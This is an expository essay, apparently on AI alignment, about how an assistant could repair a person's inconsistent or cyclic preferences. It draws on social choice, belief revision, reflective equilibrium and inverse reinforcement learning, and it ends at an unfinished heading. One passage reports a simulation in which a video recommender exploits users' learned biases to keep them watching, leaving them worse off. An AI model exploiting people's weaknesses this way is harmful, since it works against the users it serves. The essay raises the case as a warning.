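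An assistant might keep several orders, chosen so that every consistent part of the person's preferences survives in at least one. niplav gives the example of someone whose preferences are consistent among fruits and among dairy products, but not across food in general. For the woman with three evenings, two orders are enough. The order A, B, C keeps her preferences for A over B and B over C, and the order B, C, A keeps her preference for C over A.

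The number of orders needed to keep every largest possible consistent sub-ranking can grow exponentially with the number of options. niplav proves this by stacking k three-way cycles, so that the person prefers every option in a higher cycle to every option in a lower one. Each of these sub-rankings contains one link from each cycle, so there are 3ᵏ of them. A single order can agree with at most two of the three links in each cycle, so it contains at most 2ᵏ of the sub-rankings. Keeping them all therefore takes at least (3/2)ᵏ orders. With 20 cycles, or 60 options, that is at least 3,326.

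### Dropping statements instead of links

People often express preferences as general statements, and one statement can rank many pairs at once. Rauer, Basu and colleagues (2026), in *Eliminating Inconsistencies among CP-Theory Qualitative Preferences*, study how to make a set of statements consistent by discarding some of them. They have groups of people in mind, but the same reasoning applies to one person who contradicts herself. Their example uses abstract variables, and it translates easily into dinners. Suppose someone says:

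1. I prefer white wine to red, whatever the main course.
2. With fish, I prefer white wine to red.
3. With red wine, I prefer fish to meat.
4. With either wine, I prefer meat to fish.
5. With either main course, I prefer red wine to white.

In the original, the first statement is strong enough to rank any dinner with white wine above any dinner with red. The smallest repair is to discard two statements, either 3 and 5 or 4 and 5. Counting statements gives no reason to prefer either option, but statement 4 ranks two pairs of dinners, one for each wine, while statement 3 ranks only one. To lose as few comparisons as possible, the assistant should discard 3 and 5. Meat with white wine then ranks highest. If it discards 4 and 5 instead, she has no preference between meat and fish with white wine.

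An assistant that cut links directly could instead discard statement 5, keep her preference for meat when the wine is white, and remove it when the wine is red. This loses three comparisons, the same number as the best repair by statements, and leaves statement 3 intact. Rauer and colleagues exclude such repairs because no selection of the original statements produces the result. Excluding them seems too strict if she would happily say that she meant statement 4 to apply only to white wine. Rauer and colleagues are working on ways to alter statements instead of removing them.

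Both versions of the problem are NP-complete. In tests that combined the statements of three simulated people about outcomes with three to nine two-valued features, the repairs that lost the fewest comparisons discarded about 60 percent more statements than necessary. The repairs that discarded the fewest statements lost 6 percent more comparisons than necessary with simple statements, and 30 percent more when the simulated people could also state that one feature mattered more than another.

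### Do individuals really have cycles?

All of these repairs assume that the woman's percentages reveal a cycle in her preferences. The best-known evidence that individuals have cycles comes from an experiment in Tversky's *Intransitivity of Preferences* (1969), which used five gambles, a to e. Gamble a paid $5.00 with a probability of 7/24. Each following gamble paid 25 cents less and had a probability 1/24 higher, down to $4.00 with a probability of 11/24 for gamble e. Participants saw the payoffs as numbers but the probabilities only as sectors of a disc, which made small differences in probability easy to ignore. Tversky expected some people to choose by payoff between neighbouring gambles and by probability between a and e.

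Tversky screened 18 Harvard undergraduates and kept the eight who showed signs of this pattern. Over five weekly sessions, each of them chose between every pair 20 times. Six had majority choices that formed a cycle, and for five of them the result was statistically significant. One participant picked a over b every time, b over c 80 percent of the time, c over d 90 percent, and d over e 75 percent, but picked e over a 80 percent of the time. Another accurately said that he went by payoff when the gambles were close and by probability when they were far apart. When Tversky asked him whether this might lead to intransitive choices, he replied, "I do not think so, but I am not sure."

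Tversky said he was only trying to find out whether he could reliably produce violations of transitivity, not whether people's preferences are generally transitive. He also selected his participants for this pattern. The results therefore don't show how common cycles are.

*Transitivity of Preferences* (Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober, 2011) challenges the practice of inferring a person's preferences from what they choose most often. It describes a student who repeatedly offers his advisor a choice between two of three meeting places. She picks the alumni centre over the library two thirds of the time, the library over the coffee shop two thirds of the time, and the coffee shop over the alumni centre two thirds of the time. She always picks the place nearest to where she has just taught, and she teaches in one building on Mondays, another on Wednesdays and a third on Fridays, so her preferences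 on any one day are transitive.

The woman with the free evenings could be like this too. Suppose she has three moods, and ranks the options A, B, C on 40 percent of evenings, C, A, B on 35 percent, and B, C, A on 25 percent. She then picks A over B in the first two moods, or 75 percent of the time. She picks B over C in the first and third, or 65 percent of the time, and C over A in the second and third, or 60 percent. These moods reproduce her choices exactly, and her preferences are coherent on every evening.

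A mixture of orders cannot produce every set of percentages. Any one order matches at most two of the three links in a cycle, so the three percentages in a mixture can add up to no more than 200. The woman's add up to exactly 200, and the mixture above is the only one that fits. If she had picked C over A 65 percent of the time, no mixture of coherent moods could have produced her percentages. Regenwetter and colleagues call this limit the triangle inequality, and they tested it on data from many studies of people and animals, including some designed to produce cycles. They found violations about as often as chance would produce them in a test with a 5 percent false-alarm rate.

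Some of Tversky's raw figures exceed the limit. The participant who always picked a over b also picked b over e 55 percent of the time and e over a 80 percent of the time, which adds up to 235. With only 20 choices per pair, some excess could be chance, though a few individuals may still have real cycles. According to *Risky decision making*, a later article, several attempts to repeat Tversky's study did not reproduce his pattern. The dispute has not ended, and more than fifty years after his experiment, Ranyard, Montgomery and Luckman (2024) were still comparing explanations of such violations in *Violations of transitive preference*.

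The psychologist Michael Birnbaum objected to how Regenwetter and colleagues model changing preferences. His paper *Testing Mixture Models of Transitive Preference* (2011) describes their approach as assuming that people draw a new preference order at random for every choice. He and a colleague had instead assumed that a person's true preferences stay fixed within a block of trials and that random errors account for the remaining variation.

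Percentages alone can't distinguish these accounts, but an assistant could learn more by asking the woman all three questions in one evening. If her mood lasts the whole evening and she makes no errors, her answers will never form a cycle. If she draws a new mood for each question, she will pick A over B, B over C and C over A about 29 percent of the time (0.75 × 0.65 × 0.60). If her preference really is cyclic and she seldom makes mistakes, she will give those same three answers on most evenings, but her percentages would then have to be higher than they are.

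If she does have moods, the assistant may not need to repair her preferences, because it can find out which mood she is in and book accordingly. This works for evenings out, but not for lasting decisions, such as buying a season ticket for one of the three. For those, the assistant has to combine the moods, and a majority vote among them brings the cycle back, since she prefers A to B on 75 percent of evenings, B to C on 65 percent, and C to A on 60 percent. It could instead use the ranking from her most common mood, which is A, B, C, but she is in a different mood on most evenings.

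### Language models with several orderings

Language models also make cyclic choices when asked to compare things in pairs. In *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026) tested whether mixtures explain these cycles. They use "preferences" to mean only patterns in a model's choices, and make no claim about the mechanism that produces them. They gave seven models four tasks with 50 items each: comparing jokes by how funny they were, people by whom a runaway car should sacrifice, cities by population, and isotopes by half-life. They varied the wording and the order of presentation to check that neither caused the results.

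The first test was whether a single ranking with random noise could explain the language models' choices. With this kind of noisy ranking, if A beats B and B beats C more than half the time, A must beat C at least as often as the larger of those two percentages. In nearly all cases, the choices broke this rule too often for noise to explain. GPT-OSS 20B, for example, tended to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive and the executive rather than an old woman, but strongly tended to sacrifice the old woman rather than the athlete.

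Chawla and colleagues then fitted mixtures of up to five orderings to four fifths of the pairs and used them to predict the choices in the rest. In most cases, the mixtures predicted these choices at least as well as a single ranking. The gains were largest for the moral dilemmas and the half-lives. This is good evidence against treating every cycle as noise around one ranking, at least in these models. They have between 7 and 35 billion parameters, far fewer than the leading systems. Chawla and colleagues acknowledge that their method cannot fully separate several orderings from errors that are correlated across items, and that they have no independent confirmation of the orderings they found.

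When the same analysis was applied to human answers to the moral dilemmas, the largest component, with 59 percent of the weight, gave priority to children and pregnant women. Another, with 26 percent, gave priority to doctors and executives over them. These answers came from many people, so the orderings may reflect differences between people rather than one person's changing moods.

Multiple orderings also appeared in the factual tasks, where only one order can be right. In two of the orderings fitted to DeepSeek-R1 14B, Denver ranked third by population among the cities in the set, and in the most heavily weighted one it ranked 41st. It is the 19th-largest city in the United States. Chawla and colleagues interpret the extra orderings as differing values in the moral task and as confusion in the factual one. They can tell the two apart because city populations are on record, but there is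 no comparable record for checking an ordering of whom to sacrifice.

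## Can an order of importance among commitments single out one repair?

Kemeny's rule cut the woman's preference for C over A because she acted on it least consistently. She could instead say which of her three preferences matters least to her, and the assistant could cut that one. Logicians have worked out the properties of such repairs, mostly for beliefs. Philosophers have asked whether the demand for coherence already favours one repair over another.

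### What the demand for coherence leaves open

John Broome holds that coherence requirements have wide scope, meaning that they apply to a whole combination of attitudes. If the woman prefers A to B and B to C, she can satisfy transitivity by preferring A to C or by giving up one of her two original preferences. On the rival, narrow-scope reading, transitivity requires her to prefer A to C if she has those two preferences, and she cannot comply by giving one of them up.

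Niko Kolodny defended narrow-scope readings of several requirements in *Why Be Rational?* (2005). Someone who believes she ought to exercise but doesn't intend to can reason from her belief to an intention, but she can't sensibly conclude from her lack of intention that it's false that she ought to exercise. A wide-scope requirement treats these two ways of resolving the conflict alike, so it seems to miss the difference between them.

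Kolodny's point suggests that some attitudes have authority over others, but it doesn't help with cycles. On the narrow reading, preferring A to B and B to C requires the woman to prefer A to C. Likewise, preferring B to C and C to A requires her to prefer B to A, and preferring C to A and A to B requires her to prefer C to B. If she obeyed all three requirements, her preferences would form the same cycle in reverse.

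Alex Worsnip's *Fitting Things Together* (2021) holds that attitudes are incoherent if anyone who held them all, and saw clearly that she did, would be disposed to give up at least one. This explains why people are uncomfortable when they clearly see that their preferences form a cycle, but not which preference they will give up.

The AI researcher Katja Grace asks whether an incoherent person has any more reason to become coherent than to become less coherent. In the money pump argument, the money such a person loses is a reason to reform. But she paid it for a series of swaps, each of which she considered an improvement, and Grace asks why the loss should count and the improvements should not. Grace gives the example of someone who values an apple at both $1 and $2. By trading at both rates, this person can move between any two combinations of apples and money without making a trade she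 minds. She is therefore implicitly indifferent between all the combinations, and can find as good a case for becoming less coherent as for becoming more coherent. Grace has the impression that people become more coherent over time, and would like to know why.

Part of the answer may be that the apple trader isn't indifferent between $1 and $2. Grace infers "$1 is worth $2" from "$1 is worth an apple" and "an apple is worth $2" by applying transitivity to someone who violates it. The trader would take the $2 if asked directly. This preference gives her a reason to change her exchange rates, but only if she cares more about having money than about keeping both rates. So she needs some view of which of her commitments matter most, including where coherence ranks, before she has a reason to repair anything.

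### How logicians remove a belief

The standard theory of how to give up beliefs comes from a 1985 paper by Carlos Alchourrón, Peter Gärdenfors and David Makinson, and goes by their initials, AGM. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic of Belief Revision* (2006) explains, it represents a person's beliefs as a set of sentences that includes everything that follows from them. Removing a sentence from this set is called contraction, and AGM lays down six basic postulates for it:

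- Closure: the remaining beliefs still include all their logical consequences.
- Success: the removed sentence no longer follows from the rest, unless it is a logical truth.
- Inclusion: contraction adds nothing new.
- Vacuity: removing something the person didn't believe changes nothing.
- Extensionality: removing either of two logically equivalent sentences has the same result.
- Recovery: putting the removed sentence back restores all the original beliefs.

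Recovery is the most disputed postulate. Suppose someone reads that Cleopatra had a son and a daughter, then learns that the book is a novel and stops believing that she had any children. If a reliable source later tells him that she had a child, Recovery would require him to believe again that she had both a son and a daughter.

Contraction uses the largest consistent subsets of a person's commitments, which logicians call remainders. The woman has four commitments: A over B, B over C, C over A, and transitivity. Any three of these are consistent but all four are not, assuming that she cannot prefer one evening to another and also the reverse, so there are four remainders.

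| Commitment given up | What the rest amount to |
|---|---|
| C over A | the order A, B, C |
| B over C | the order C, A, B |
| A over B | the order B, C, A |
| Transitivity | the cycle, kept as it is |

She could keep a single remainder, which is called maxichoice contraction. She could keep only what all four remainders have in common, which is called full meet contraction, but she would lose everything because each commitment is missing from one remainder. In partial meet contraction, which lies between the two, she selects the remainders she thinks best and keeps what they have in common. If she thinks the orders A, B, C and C, A, B are equally good and better than the rest, she keeps transitivity and her preference for A over B, and leaves open where C goes.

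Alchourrón, Gärdenfors and Makinson proved that a way of contracting beliefs satisfies the six postulates if and only if it is a partial meet contraction. The postulates place almost no limits on how the person selects the best remainders, and she could even use one standard today and another tomorrow.

Applying this to contradictory commitments requires changing it so that repairs start from a belief base, a list of only those commitments that a person holds in their own right. In classical logic, everything follows from a contradiction, so if the woman's commitments included all their consequences, she would be committed to every sentence, and so would everyone else with a cycle.

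The repair can depend on which commitments go on the list. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's example, Abe and Bob both believe that the Liberal Party will support a steel subsidy and that Ms Smith, a Liberal member of parliament, will vote for it. Abe holds the two beliefs separately, while Bob believes that Smith will vote for the subsidy if and only if her party supports it. When both learn that the party is against it, Abe still expects Smith to vote for the subsidy, but Bob now expects her not to. Two people with the same preferences could likewise need different repairs if one prefers A to B for its own sake and the other only because of something else she is about to give up.

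### Entrenchment

In 1988, Gärdenfors and Makinson proposed that people give up beliefs in order of epistemic entrenchment, starting with the least entrenched. Their ordering must satisfy five conditions. It must be transitive. If one sentence implies another, the implied sentence must be at least as entrenched, because giving it up requires also giving up the sentence that implies it. "Both p and q" must be at least as entrenched as one of the two, because giving up either is enough to give up "both p and q". Sentences the person doesn't believe come at the bottom, and only logical truths come at the very top. It follows that any two sentences can be compared.

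The ordering determines which beliefs a contraction removes. When someone gives up p, she keeps another belief q if and only if "p or q" is more entrenched than p. Suppose the woman has decided to accept transitivity. She must then stop accepting that she has all three preferences together, so p is the statement that joins them. By the conditions above, p is exactly as entrenched as the least entrenched of the three. If q is one of the preferences, "p or q" means the same as q. She therefore gives up the least entrenched preference, or all those that tie for least entrenched, and keeps the rest.

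Suppose she cares most about preferring A to B, then about preferring B to C, and least about preferring C to A. She gives up the last preference and ranks the options A, B, C. Now suppose instead that C is choir practice, she would hate to become someone who skips it for A, and she cares least about preferring B to C. She gives up that preference and ranks the options C, A, B. Both orderings meet all five conditions, and both repairs are minimal.

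She might also rank transitivity below all three preferences. Standard AGM revision always accepts new information, so if transitivity is the new information, she has to give up at least one preference. A variant called semi-revision lets her reject new information if it matters less to her than whatever it contradicts. She would then keep the cycle, and an assistant that insisted on ranking her evenings would be imposing a commitment she had considered and rejected.

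Requiring an entrenchment ordering is equivalent to adding two postulates to the six for partial meet contraction. The added postulates require a person to choose in a stable way when she gives up one of several things. Anyone who satisfies all eight behaves as if she had an entrenchment ordering, but the postulates allow any ordering that meets the five conditions.

### From beliefs to preferences

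One can apply the theory to preferences by replacing ordinary beliefs with sentences such as "p is at least as good as q". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy credits this approach to Sven Ove Hansson, in 1995, and to later work by Till Grüne-Yanoff and Hansson, among others. It also notes that AGM seems to need some modification. The mustard shopper shows one reason, since her new taste alone didn't settle which brand should move.

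Haret and Wallner (2021), in *An AGM Approach to Revising Preferences*, study a person who has a ranking and then receives a new preference that she must accept. Their later paper, *An Axiomatic Approach to Revising Preferences*, gives the example of a streaming service that ranks an arthouse film above a biopic and the biopic above a comedy. The user then says that he prefers the comedy to the arthouse film, so the service has to reverse their order. The new ranking can be comedy, arthouse, biopic or biopic, comedy, arthouse. Each reverses two of the three pairs in the old ranking, so counting reversals gives a tie.

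A different measure of distance wouldn't break the tie, provided that it ignores what the films are called and is the same in both directions. If the old ranking is abc and the candidates are cab and bca, then renaming a as c, b as a, and c as b turns abc into cab and bca into abc. The distance from abc to bca must therefore equal the distance from cab to abc, which is the same as the distance from abc to cab. Haret and Wallner use this to prove that no measure with these and two other natural properties can always give a result that a single statement of preferences expresses. The two tied orders agree only that the comedy beats the arthouse film, and that statement alone would also allow comedy, biopic, arthouse, which is the exact reverse of the old ranking.

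A ranking of the user's preferences by importance singles out one repair. Haret and Wallner's procedure starts from the new preference and everything in the old ranking that doesn't conflict with it. It then goes through the old preferences between neighbouring films, from most to least important, and adds each one unless it would create a cycle. If preferring arthouse to biopic matters more than preferring biopic to comedy, the result is comedy, arthouse, biopic. Haret and Wallner also prove that any method that always returns a single order and satisfies four consistency axioms behaves as if it followed such a ranking. An observer could reconstruct the ranking by presenting new preferences that force a choice between two old ones and watching which survives. In the 2021 version, which allows ties in importance, the service gives up both old preferences when they are equally important and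 leaves the biopic unplaced.

The procedure assumes that one preference is new and must stay, but the preferences in the woman's cycle all appeared over the same few months, so the assistant must first decide which one to treat as new. If it treats the preference for C over A as new, it rules out the order A, B, C, which Kemeny's rule selected.

Even a fixed order of importance can give surprising results. In an example adapted from Haret and Wallner, a user ranks four films in the order a, b, c, d. He cares most about a over b, then b over c, and least about c over d. He now reports that he prefers d to a. The procedure keeps his two most important preferences, drops c over d, and returns d, a, b, c. Suppose he then reports that he also prefers c to a. Together with a over b, this implies c over b, so the procedure drops b over c. It can now keep c over d, and it returns c, d, a, b. His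 least important preference has been restored and a more important one dropped, though neither report compared b with c or c with d. An assistant that tried to infer what he cares about from which preferences survive would have to allow for this.

Haret and Wallner's aim is that when a person chooses which preference to give up, "whatever the choice is, it is made in a coherent way." They don't claim to say which preference the person should give up.

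### Where does the ordering come from?

According to Gärdenfors, a person who has to give up either a belief in a law of nature or a belief in a single fact should generally keep the law, because it explains and predicts far more. But *Belief Revision*, an essay on the website of the philosopher John Pollock, describes a common conviction that logic does not determine which beliefs to reject, and adds that orderings such as entrenchment could be taken to reflect personal preferences. There is less basis for ranking preferences than for ranking beliefs. A general preference such as "I'd rather see friends than stay in" may account for many of someone's choices, but that doesn't show that it matters more to her than the one evening on which she wants to be alone.

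An order of importance could come from the person herself. Stuart Armstrong, an AI alignment researcher, has outlined a way to combine someone's preferences into a single utility function using her own meta-preferences. He starts from partial preferences, the mental judgments people make when they compare two situations that differ in one respect, such as being rich rather than poor. Each is weighted by how strongly the person holds it. The procedure groups similar preferences, extends them to new situations, puts them on a common scale, and adds them up. Meta-preferences then raise or lower the weights. A higher-level wish doesn't automatically take priority. In Armstrong's example, a vague desire to live up to some formal standard need not override a strong love for a particular person.

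In a simplified version, the size of the adjustment can change which evening comes first. Suppose each of the woman's preferences adds its weight to the score of the evening it favours and subtracts the same amount from the score of the other. A over B has weight 5, B over C has weight 3, and C over A has weight 2. A then scores 3, B scores −2, and C scores −1, so A comes first. She also wishes she were more devoted to her choir, and this raises the weight of C over A but doesn't determine by how much. If the weight rises to 3, A still comes first. If it rises to 5, C comes first with 2 points, against 0 for A.

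Armstrong accepts that a procedure like his contains arbitrary choices. He thinks the procedure constructs the utility function rather than discovering it, and he aims for an adequate result rather than an ideal one. He hopes that different reasonable versions would all avoid disasters. That may be enough for safety, but it lets the designer partly decide the person's ranking. When a critic objected that many people have terrible meta-preferences, Armstrong replied that he would give more weight to those people's ordinary preferences. But the judgment that a person's meta-preferences are terrible may not be that person's own.

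Armstrong also argues that people have meta-preferences about consistency itself. Someone who lives in Berkeley, works in San Francisco and likes to spend weekends in San Jose keeps paying to travel in a circle, but has no error to correct. Someone else may want a certain amount of company each week, and so seek people out on some days and avoid them on others. An observer could treat this as an error, as a genuine preference for a weekly average, or as a means to something deeper, such as feeling connected. Armstrong warns against relying on any one of these readings. If every fluctuation is an error, the person has few preferences left, but if none is, every passing mood counts as a value. And if everything is a means to a few deeper goals, the AI could satisfy those goals directly, without any friends. He thinks the choice between readings has to depend on her meta-preferences, and that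 her preferences can be called "consistent" only after that choice is made.

This answers Grace's question for some people. Someone who wants to be consistent has a reason to become consistent, and the strength of that wish determines how much she should give up for it. It also means that a person who doesn't care about consistency, or who would rather keep her moods, has no such reason to let an assistant make her preferences consistent.

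Another approach distinguishes commitments by kind. In *Constructive Alignment*, Kanwal and Tran (2026) divide preferences into four layers: short-term wants, practical goals, identity, and values. They propose limits on how AI systems may influence the way these develop. Under one limit, a system may act only in ways that keep the total disagreement between a person's layers over time below a set level, with distant conflicts given less weight if appropriate. In their example, a parent works longer hours to support her family, and the hours begin to undermine her commitment to it. Kanwal and Tran write that restoring coherence may require her to revise the practical goal so that it serves the commitment again.

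This verdict about the parent is plausible, but it doesn't follow from the formula, because D would fall just as far if she stopped caring about her family and kept working. Kanwal and Tran's limits on how much and how fast a system may change someone's preferences would count against that outcome, but they apply to practical goals as well as to identity. The added judgment that goals should serve the commitments behind them is what protects the family. That judgment seems right when she took up the goal for the sake of the commitment, much as Bob's expectation about Smith depended on her party. It is less clear for someone whose idea of who she is came from her parents and makes her miserable, while her short-term wants would serve her better.

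The limits that Kanwal and Tran call meta-preferences are rules for the system, and they don't have to match anything the user wants for herself. Kanwal and Tran describe the set as "not uniquely correct" and leave open how to measure disagreement and how much of it to allow.

### Principles against cases

Moral views raise the same problem when a general principle conflicts with a judgment about a particular case. Most philosophers use a method that John Rawls named reflective equilibrium. A person adjusts both her principles and her judgments until they agree, and neither automatically takes priority.

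Suppose someone thinks that he must wade into a pond to save a drowning child, even if it ruins his clothes. He also thinks that he may buy new clothes rather than spend the same money saving a child overseas, and that distance makes no moral difference. The philosopher Peter Singer used a similar pair of cases to argue that people in rich countries should give much more. But one could also conclude that distance matters, or that the cases differ in some other way that matters. Any of these conclusions may make the person's views consistent.

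Claus Beisbart, Gregor Betz and Georg Brun turned the method into a computer model in *Making Reflective Equilibrium Precise* (2021). The simulated person has a set of commitments and a theory. The model scores how well the theory accounts for the commitments, how systematic the theory is, and how close the commitments stay to the original ones. It picks the best theory for the current commitments, then the best commitments given that theory, and repeats until nothing changes. For the man at the pond, giving heavy weight to how systematic the theory is would tend to favour the simple principle about distance, if the alternative needs a special exception. Giving heavy weight to closeness to the original commitments would not settle whether to give up the principle or the permission to buy clothes, since either way he loses one commitment.

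In *Does Reflective Equilibrium Help Us Converge?* (2023), Andreas Freivogel used the model to test whether reflection brings different views together. Reflection increased agreement in the simulations but did not always lead to a unique result. Freivogel concludes that several views can be justified, but not every view. For an assistant, this would mean that careful reflection shortens the list of admissible repairs but can't be relied on to reduce it to one. The simulations used artificial reasoners working with small sets of sentences, so they don't show how often a real person would face more than one equilibrium.

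### The regress

Every method that uses an order of importance assumes that the order is itself coherent. Gärdenfors and Makinson require entrenchment to be transitive and complete, which are the same rules that people's preferences break. If the woman's preferences can be circular, so can her views about which preferences matter most. She would then need another ordering to repair those views, and that ordering might need repair too. Armstrong deals with this by arranging meta-preferences in levels, so that each refers only to those below it, and by starting from a default method that the designer chooses and strong meta-preferences can change. He acknowledges that some meta-preferences don't fit into levels, such as a wish to give less weight to all simple meta-preferences, which is itself a simple meta-preference.

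The best reply is that a repair rarely needs the whole ordering. To break her cycle, the woman only has to know which of the three preferences she would give up first. She can know that even if she is confused about the other two and about almost everything else she cares about. If she does know, she doesn't need to ask what ranks her rankings, just as Fred didn't need a theory of his wishes to know that he didn't want to act on hatred. The regress begins only when she can't say which preference she would give up first, or when her answer conflicts with something else she thinks about her preferences.

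Lindström and Rabinowicz allow for such cases by dropping the assumption that any two beliefs can be compared in entrenchment. They treat revision as a relation that can link one starting point to several equally reasonable results. If the woman says that A over B must stay but that she cannot compare the other two preferences, the orders A, B, C and C, A, B both remain possible. The assistant can tell her that A comes before B, but if it also tells her where C belongs, it is using a ranking of the other two preferences that she doesn't have.

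## Can behaviour reveal the true preferences beneath the inconsistency?

If the woman with the free evenings cannot say which preference she would give up, the assistant could study her behaviour instead. Perhaps her preferences are coherent, and her choices form a cycle only because she makes mistakes in acting on them. If the assistant could identify those mistakes, it could correct for them and recover her underlying ranking.

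Inverse reinforcement learning is the computer science term for inferring someone's goals from their behaviour. Most methods assume that people choose the best option, apart from random slips. But people also make systematic mistakes, so the assistant would have to work out her goals and mistakes together.

### One behaviour, many explanations

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved that behaviour alone cannot separate a person's preferences from their irrationality. In their model, a reward function R gives every action in every situation a number between −1 and 1, according to how much the person wants it. A planner p, which includes all the person's skills, habits and biases, turns R into a policy π that specifies what the person would do in every situation, so p(R) = π. They assume that the AI inferring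 the preferences already knows the whole policy, so it would learn nothing more by watching the person.

Suppose a man called Joe always takes whichever of the cake and the fruit is at the front of a cafeteria counter. Here are three explanations:

- Joe is perfectly rational. Taking the item at the front has a reward of 1, anything else has a reward of 0, and his planner picks the highest reward.
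- Joe is perfectly anti-rational. Taking the item at the front has a reward of −1, anything else has a reward of 0, and his planner picks the lowest reward.
- Joe is indifferent. Everything has a reward of 0, and his planner produces the same behaviour whatever the rewards are.

All three predict every choice he makes. So do more natural explanations, for instance that he wants fruit but a prominent cake distracts him, or that he wants cake but prominent fruit distracts him.

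The indifferent planner ignores the rewards, so Joe will behave the same way if we replace the zeros with any other numbers. This proves that any reward function is compatible with any behaviour.

Some ambiguities in inverse reinforcement learning are harmless. Doubling all the rewards, for example, leaves their order unchanged. Others disappear once the AI has watched a person in enough different environments. The ambiguity between preferences and irrationality remains even when the AI knows what the person would do in every situation. Armstrong and Mindermann also cite a result by Everitt and colleagues that, whatever the AI does, there is some reward function under which it loses at least half as much as the worst policy could lose under any reward function.

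### Why simplicity doesn't help

When several explanations fit the data equally well, scientists often prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces a description of the planner and the reward function.

A program can compute Joe's policy from any explanation of his behaviour by running the planner on the rewards, so no explanation can be much simpler than the policy itself. A program can also construct each of the three explanations above from the policy with a few extra instructions, such as "give a reward of 1 to whatever he does and 0 to everything else". All three are therefore close to the simplest possible.

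Every explanation of behaviour also has an opposite that is about as simple. Suppose one explanation is that Joe wants fruit and has a planner with realistic faults. A second explanation reverses the sign of every reward and has the planner reverse the signs back before it does anything else. It predicts the same behaviour with a barely longer program, but in it Joe wants to avoid fruit.

These results hold in any programming language that can briefly express a few basic operations, such as reversing a sign or finding the largest number in a list. They can fail in a language designed to give a particular explanation the shortest code. Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that sensible explanations are more complex than the three odd ones, because an account of human error has to include many details. For example, it has to explain why irrelevant numbers affect what people will pay for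 chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. If the conjecture is true, a preference for simplicity counts against the sensible explanations. Simplicity also cannot distinguish an explanation from its opposite, whether or not the conjecture is true.

It may still be possible to find out what Joe wants, since people judge each other's wants and mistakes all the time and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people share assumptions they did not learn from observation, and call these normative assumptions. *The dangers in algorithms learning humans' values and irrationalities* (Gorman and Armstrong, 2022) gives some examples. One is that a person who is red in the face and shouting insults is probably angry, and that this isn't a good thing. Another is that moral values matter more than tastes, which is an order of importance like those logicians use to repair beliefs.

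Looking at what happens in a person's brain might also help. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine a poker player with a very strong hand, who will lose only if her opponent holds one particular pair of cards. He bets confidently, and she calls. She may want his money and expect to win because of her cards, or she may want to flatter him by letting him win and expect to lose because of his confidence. Different mental steps would lead her to call in each case. An observer who could read those steps could tell the two motives apart, but only after working out what each step represents.

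### Inferring preferences and biases together

In practice, researchers narrow down the preferences that could explain someone's behaviour by specifying in advance what mistakes people can make. Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2016), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, did this with simulated people walking to a restaurant. Alice takes the shortest route to a vegetarian cafe, but it goes past a donut shop and she eats there instead. Beth has similar tastes but foresees the temptation, so she takes a longer route that avoids the shop.

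Their program considers many possible walkers. Each has a value for every restaurant, beliefs about which ones are open, a degree of randomness, and a rate at which delayed rewards lose value. Some walkers foresee how near temptations will affect them, and others don't. The program calculates how likely each walker would be to take the observed route, and combines this with how plausible that walker was to begin with:

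P(walker | route) ∝ P(route | walker) × P(walker).

In one test, a person ate at the donut shop twice and at the cafe once. From these choices, the program calculated a probability of 0.59 that she preferred the cafe. A program that allowed only random errors inferred that she preferred the donut shop and classified the cafe visit as an error.

Several explanations can fit the same walk. If a noodle shop near the end of Beth's route is closed, she may be avoiding the donuts, or she may want noodles and not know the shop is closed. Evans and colleagues also asked 120 people, who had seen earlier walks suggesting a preference for the cafe, to rate explanations of the two walks. They rated highest the explanations that Alice gave in to temptation and that Beth avoided it.

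This shows that the program's assumptions resemble the ones people make about each other. But the figure of 0.59 depends on treating the pull of a nearby donut as a bias. Someone who thought Alice valued spontaneous treats could explain the same walks by giving donuts a higher reward when the shop is close. The program rules out this explanation because it gives each restaurant a fixed value.

Later researchers have mostly changed the assumptions rather than dropped them. In 2018, Chris Cundy and Daniel Filan accounted for errors that arise when people divide their plans into tasks and subtasks. Armstrong and Mindermann see promise in a method that starts with a planner whose only errors are random, then adapts it to fit someone who makes systematic mistakes. Gorman and Armstrong expect programmers to add assumptions, watch what the AI does, and refine those assumptions by trial and error.

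They also warn that an AI can exploit the biases it learns about. In their simulation, a system recommends one of 1,000 videos each day. Some features of a video match the user's preferences, and others, such as cliffhangers, play on weaknesses. A system that knew both and tried to keep people watching succeeded about 77 percent of the time, but left them worse off than if they had done something else. Another system with the same knowledge chose the video each user would prefer. People finished only 46 percent of its videos, but it left them better off.

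### Preference purification

Economists face a similar problem when they judge policies by how well they satisfy people's preferences. *Preference purification and the inner rational agent* (Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden, 2016) describes an experiment with coffee mugs. Students who could choose between a mug and money valued the mug at a median of $3.12, while students who were given the mug and could then sell it wanted a median of $7.12. Both groups went home with either a mug or money, so it is hard to see why the values should differ. But we can't tell from this whether $3.12 is too low or $7.12 is too high.

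A common response is to ask what people would choose if they made no reasoning errors. Following the philosopher Daniel Hausman, Infante and colleagues call this preference purification. Cass Sunstein and Richard Thaler, who popularized nudging people towards better choices, say they want to make people "better off, as judged by themselves". They compare people's actual decisions with the decisions those people would make if they had full attention, complete information, unlimited cognitive ability and complete self-control.

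Han Bleichrodt, Jose-Luis Pinto-Prades and Peter Wakker proposed a way to calculate purified preferences. Their example is a doctor who must choose a treatment for an unconscious patient, using the patient's inconsistent answers to an earlier survey. They fit a psychological model to the answers, in which people give some probabilities too much or too little weight, then replace those weights with the true probabilities.

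We can apply this to the person from Gustafsson's example who prefers $1 million for certain to an even chance of $3 million, but also prefers a one-in-three chance of $3 million to a two-in-three chance of $1 million. Suppose she treats an even chance as if it were 0.42, a one-in-three chance as 0.34, and a two-in-three chance as 0.51. If $3 million has a utility of 1 and nothing has a utility of 0, her first choice implies that the utility of $1 million is above 0.42. Her second implies that it is below 0.34 / 0.51, or about 0.67. Using the true probabilities, she should take the certain million if its utility is above 0.5 and gamble if it is below. Her answers to other questions could narrow the range enough to show which she should choose.

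So purification can select one repair, provided that her unusual weights are mistakes. Infante and colleagues doubt that they are. The question states the probabilities, so she knows them and would give the right chance of winning if asked. Behaving as if she held a false belief doesn't show that she holds one.

### The inner rational agent

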